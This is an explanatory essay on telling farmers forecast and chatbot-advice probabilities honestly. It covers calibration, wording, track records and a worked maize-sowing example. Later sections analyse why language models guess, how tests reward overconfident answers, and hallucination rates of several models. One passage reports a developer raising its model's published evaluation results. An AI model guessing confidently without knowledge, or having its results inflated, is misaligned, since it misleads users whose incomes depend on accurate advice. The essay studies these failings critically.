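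Chatbots have two advantages over weather services. They can ask the user questions, and their providers can learn from mistakes faster, because the mistakes are spread over many farmers instead of all coming from the same season's weather. If experts check 400 randomly chosen answers about pests, the provider can estimate the accuracy of such answers to within about 5 percentage points. This check might take weeks, while a weather service needs decades to check its seasonal odds.

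### Wording the odds

A probability is only useful if the listener knows what it refers to. In Telangana, whether the monsoon came on time depended on how strictly one defined its start. "Rain by 20 June" is therefore a poor message for a farmer who needs to know the chance of enough rain to sow by 20 June with no long dry spell afterwards. Naming the event and the period also settles in advance what will count as an error. But a more specific message is longer, and its probability is lower. The chance of lasting rain might be 70% within two weeks but only 40% within the next week.

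Numbers avoid the ambiguity of phrases such as "pretty sure". A short frequency explanation helps people interpret the number, such as "in about seven of ten situations like this one, lasting rain follows". The students who managed road salt did slightly better with days out of 100 than with percentages. The explanation should be part of the forecast, because coffee growers who received it in separate calls answered fewer forecast calls.

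Exact figures can suggest more precision than the adviser has, so "about 7 in 10" is better than "68%". Rounding costs the user little. A 5-point error in the stated chance changes the decision only for people whose threshold for acting lies between the stated chance and the correct one. Under the cost-loss rule, those people lose on average at most 5% of the avoidable loss, or $25 if that loss is $500.

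Showing the usual odds next to the forecast lets a farmer see how much the risk has changed. A 45% chance of a dry season sounds reassuring to a farmer who doesn't know that the usual figure is 33%. The usual odds should take into account what she can already see, such as the late monsoon in the Indian example. No trial has measured the separate effect of showing the usual odds, and some people will remember them instead of the forecast.

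Many people will hear a forecast from someone else, who may leave out how certain it is. An adviser could make that less likely by putting both chances in one sentence, such as "seven chances in ten that the rain lasts, three in ten that it stops", because it is hard to repeat only half of that without noticing that something is missing. Including the date and the forecaster's name would help a farmer who hears the forecast from three neighbours recognise that they are all repeating the same one. However, a sentence short enough to repeat will leave out other details, and researchers still need to test such wording with farmers.

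### Track records, updates and mistakes

People need a track record to decide how much to rely on a new source, although the Telangana trial couldn't show how much difference one makes. The adviser should also state how many errors to expect. If a service gives three forecasts of 70%, there is about a 66% chance that at least one fails, and a farmer who knows this beforehand has less reason to give up on the service after a failure. In practice, though, a general warning of this kind did not stop coffee growers in Karnataka from reacting to false alarms. The warning may also put some people off from the start.

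An adviser's track record would deserve more trust if an outside body kept it and it covered the kind of question the user is asking. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of the test results it had published for its Astra model and went on changing others after the launch. There can be good reasons to correct a result, but a user has no way to judge them.

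An adviser should update its odds when new evidence arrives, and tell users in advance that it will. An update can still come too late, as it did for Australian farmers who had already sold their cattle. People may also take a changing number as a sign of incompetence, and too many messages can lead them to stop listening. It seems best to send an update when it could change a decision, and to point out which decisions a farmer cannot reverse.

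After the event, the adviser should report whether it was right, as the Zimbabwean workshops did by starting with the previous year's forecast. A chatbot provider has to seek out its errors, for example by asking farmers after the harvest, and can write to everyone who received an answer that experts later found to be wrong. The report should cover successes as well. A farmer can learn much more from "Of the 40 areas where we gave a 70% chance, 27 got lasting rain" than from the result in her own village, although neighbouring areas share much of their weather. The adviser will probably lose some users by admitting errors, especially early on. But people who trust a source only because nobody has told them about its mistakes are likely to rely on it too much.

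### One forecast, two farmers

Before recommending anything, a chatbot can ask what the user would lose if its advice were wrong. One question may be enough, such as whether a farmer could afford to buy seed again. The Kenyan business assistant shows why asking is useful, because it knew very little about the shops it advised. However, some farmers will stop replying, and others won't want to reveal their debts to a service that a bank or a government might run.

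Suppose a farmer receives the message "The monsoon has arrived. Sow your maize now," when there is a 70% chance that the rain will last and a 30% chance that a dry spell will kill the seedlings. Maize sown now is worth 600 dollars if the rain lasts. If it doesn't, a farmer with savings can spend 100 dollars on sowing again and harvest a late crop worth 450 dollars, but a farmer without savings gets nothing. Either farmer could instead wait two weeks, until the rain is established, and harvest a late crop worth 450 dollars.

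| Choice | Rain lasts (70%) | Dry spell (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sow now, with savings to sow again | $600 | $350 | $525 |
| Sow now, without savings | $600 | $0 | $420 |
| Wait two weeks | $450 | $450 | $450 |

The farmer with savings should sow and the one without should wait, even if neither minds risk. The first does better by sowing whenever the chance of lasting rain is above 40%, and the second only when it is above 75%. An honest message to both could begin like this:

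> There is about a 7 in 10 chance that this week's rain will last long enough for maize sown now to survive in your area. About 3 times in 10, a dry spell kills the seedlings. The usual chance at this date is 5 in 10. We will send a new estimate on Friday.

The farmer with savings would then read:

> You told us you could buy seed again. Sowing now should earn you more on average than waiting, but we suggest keeping 100 dollars in case you have to sow twice.

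The farmer without savings would read:

> We suggest waiting. If you sow now, you have about a 3 in 10 chance of losing the whole crop, and you told us you could not buy seed again. Sowing could make sense for you if the chance of lasting rain rises to 8 in 10 or more.

The last figure is a little above 75% because a family that would go hungry after a failed crop should want better than break-even odds.

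Friday's estimate matters much more to the farmer without savings. If the odds are calibrated, today's 70% is the average of the estimates that could follow it. For example, there might be a 60% chance that Friday's figure is 90% and a 40% chance that it is 40%. If waiting until Friday costs nothing, the farmer without savings can sow if the figure is 90%, for an average of 540 dollars, and wait for the late crop if it is 40%. This plan averages 504 dollars, 54 more than deciding today to wait for the late crop. The farmer with savings gains nothing by waiting for the update, because sowing is at least as good as the alternative at either figure.

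These messages suit a voice call or a chat but are too long for one text message. A shorter version could be "7 in 10: this week's rain will last. 3 in 10: dry spell kills seedlings. Can't buy seed twice? Wait." This gives the two farmers different advice without asking either for personal information.

### Probabilities, recommendations and hedging

Aitken and colleagues argue for sending probabilities instead of instructions on the assumption that the sender cannot tailor the advice to each farmer. A chatbot can tailor it to some extent, which strengthens the case for recommendations. Many people also find probabilities hard to use, and a provider that sends only a number leaves them to work out what to do with it. But a farmer will never tell a chatbot everything that matters, and if she gets only an instruction, she can't correct it for what the chatbot doesn't know. The road salt experiments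 also favour giving both a probability and a recommendation.

Providers can also hedge to protect themselves. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't help a farmer decide which answers to check. It is more useful for the adviser to mark the doubtful answers and explain what the farmer can do about the doubt. Providers have an incentive to hedge more than this, because people blame an adviser more readily for a confident mistake than for a good opportunity they missed after a vague answer.

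Public scoring would reduce that incentive. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an adviser who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting a safe-sounding 50%, and 0.30 by saying rain is certain.

### Exaggerating to make people act

The best argument for overstating certainty is that people often give good forecasts too little weight, as farmers in Telangana seem to have done. Suppose a farmer puts the chance of drought at 30%, the forecaster's actual estimate is 70%, and the forecaster's record justifies a weight of 0.8. Her belief should rise to 62%, but if she gives the forecast a weight of only 0.5, it rises to 50%. If the forecaster announced 94% instead, her belief would rise to 62%.

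This works only until she notices that droughts announced at 94% happen 70% of the time. Her trust would then fall, and once it reached 0.4, the forecaster would have to announce 110% to produce the same belief. Neighbours who took the forecast at face value would believe 94% and might sell animals or leave fields empty when they shouldn't, much as some farmers in Zimbabwe did in 1997.

Exaggeration is easier to defend in a rare emergency, when a family that ignores a flood warning could drown and the forecaster may not need to warn them again for decades. Even then it is seldom necessary, because a warning can be both urgent and true: "There is a 30% chance that the river floods tonight. Leave now, because you could not get out later." Exaggeration has little justification for decisions about crops and animals, which people face every year. If a farmer acts on an exaggerated drought warning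 and the drought doesn't come, she bears the loss without having agreed to take that risk.

### What developers' rules ask for

An honest message requires a model that can recognise when it may be wrong, and the main developers have written rules about expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A 2025 version included "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi. Guidelines are the easiest rules to override, so a company building a farm chatbot on OpenAI's model might be able to make it sound more confident. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge what they don't know and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have.

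Rules of this kind don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model should then answer when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). If L is 0.1, it should answer when it is more than 9% sure, and if L is 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. Both values fit OpenAI's ranking. The right value of L depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a dose of pesticide.

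### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It learns regular patterns such as spelling well, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact that the text doesn't contain. The researchers show that any such model can also be used to test whether statements are valid, by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. They prove that the share of false statements the model writes is at least roughly twice its error rate on that test.

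In a simplified case, a model's error rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear very often. The best sowing date for one seed variety in one district may appear once or never, so farm advice probably depends on many facts that models tend to get wrong.

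Later training often rewards guessing, when it should teach a model to leave such questions unanswered. Most popular tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Many developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

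Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They added a check in which the model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most people seeking advice would welcome that trade-off, but it would lower the model's score in a ranking by accuracy.

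Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. Models then left more questions unanswered as the penalty rose, and the check improved every model's score. But without the check, all four models were still overconfident when the penalty was three or nine points. On the questions they chose to answer, they were right less than 75% of the time with the three-point penalty and less than 90% with the nine-point penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Newer models may do better, but this suggests that telling a chatbot how much a mistake would cost a farmer makes it more careful, though still not careful enough.

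Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid them on every possible question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that they are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. A model that always declined would make no errors but would be useless, so in practice a developer has to decide how many good answers to give up to avoid a bad one.

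### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge in fields such as business, health and law. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the correct answer, rather than how often its answers are wrong.

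Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table combines these rates with the firm's other scores to estimate each model's results on 100 questions. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

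| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share correct among correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses far more readily than Gemini 4 Carbon but also answers many more questions correctly. On these figures, Fable is the better adviser if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the harm is greater than that, Carbon is better, because its roughly 7 fewer errors outweigh its 21 fewer correct answers. A farmer could therefore do better with Fable when asking for ideas and with Carbon when asking for a pesticide dose.

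Developers can change the rate considerably. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, though the November model guessed somewhat more. Effort settings also affect the rate, which was 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high. Common tests probably do encourage guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but Google's low rates show that a developer can still train a model to guess less.

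Some tests are also beginning to reward models for declining to guess when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in its overall ranking and avoiding wrong guesses 5%. If the score for avoiding wrong guesses is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that knows 58 of 100 answers and has made no errors raises its expected score by guessing at another only when it is more than about 54% sure. That is much better than rewarding every guess, but the threshold is too low for advice on which a year's income depends.

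The firm's test has no category for a wrong answer given with an honest 60% probability. To find out whether a model could write messages like those for the two maize farmers, a developer would have to ask it real questions from farmers, request a probability with every answer, and calculate its Brier score.
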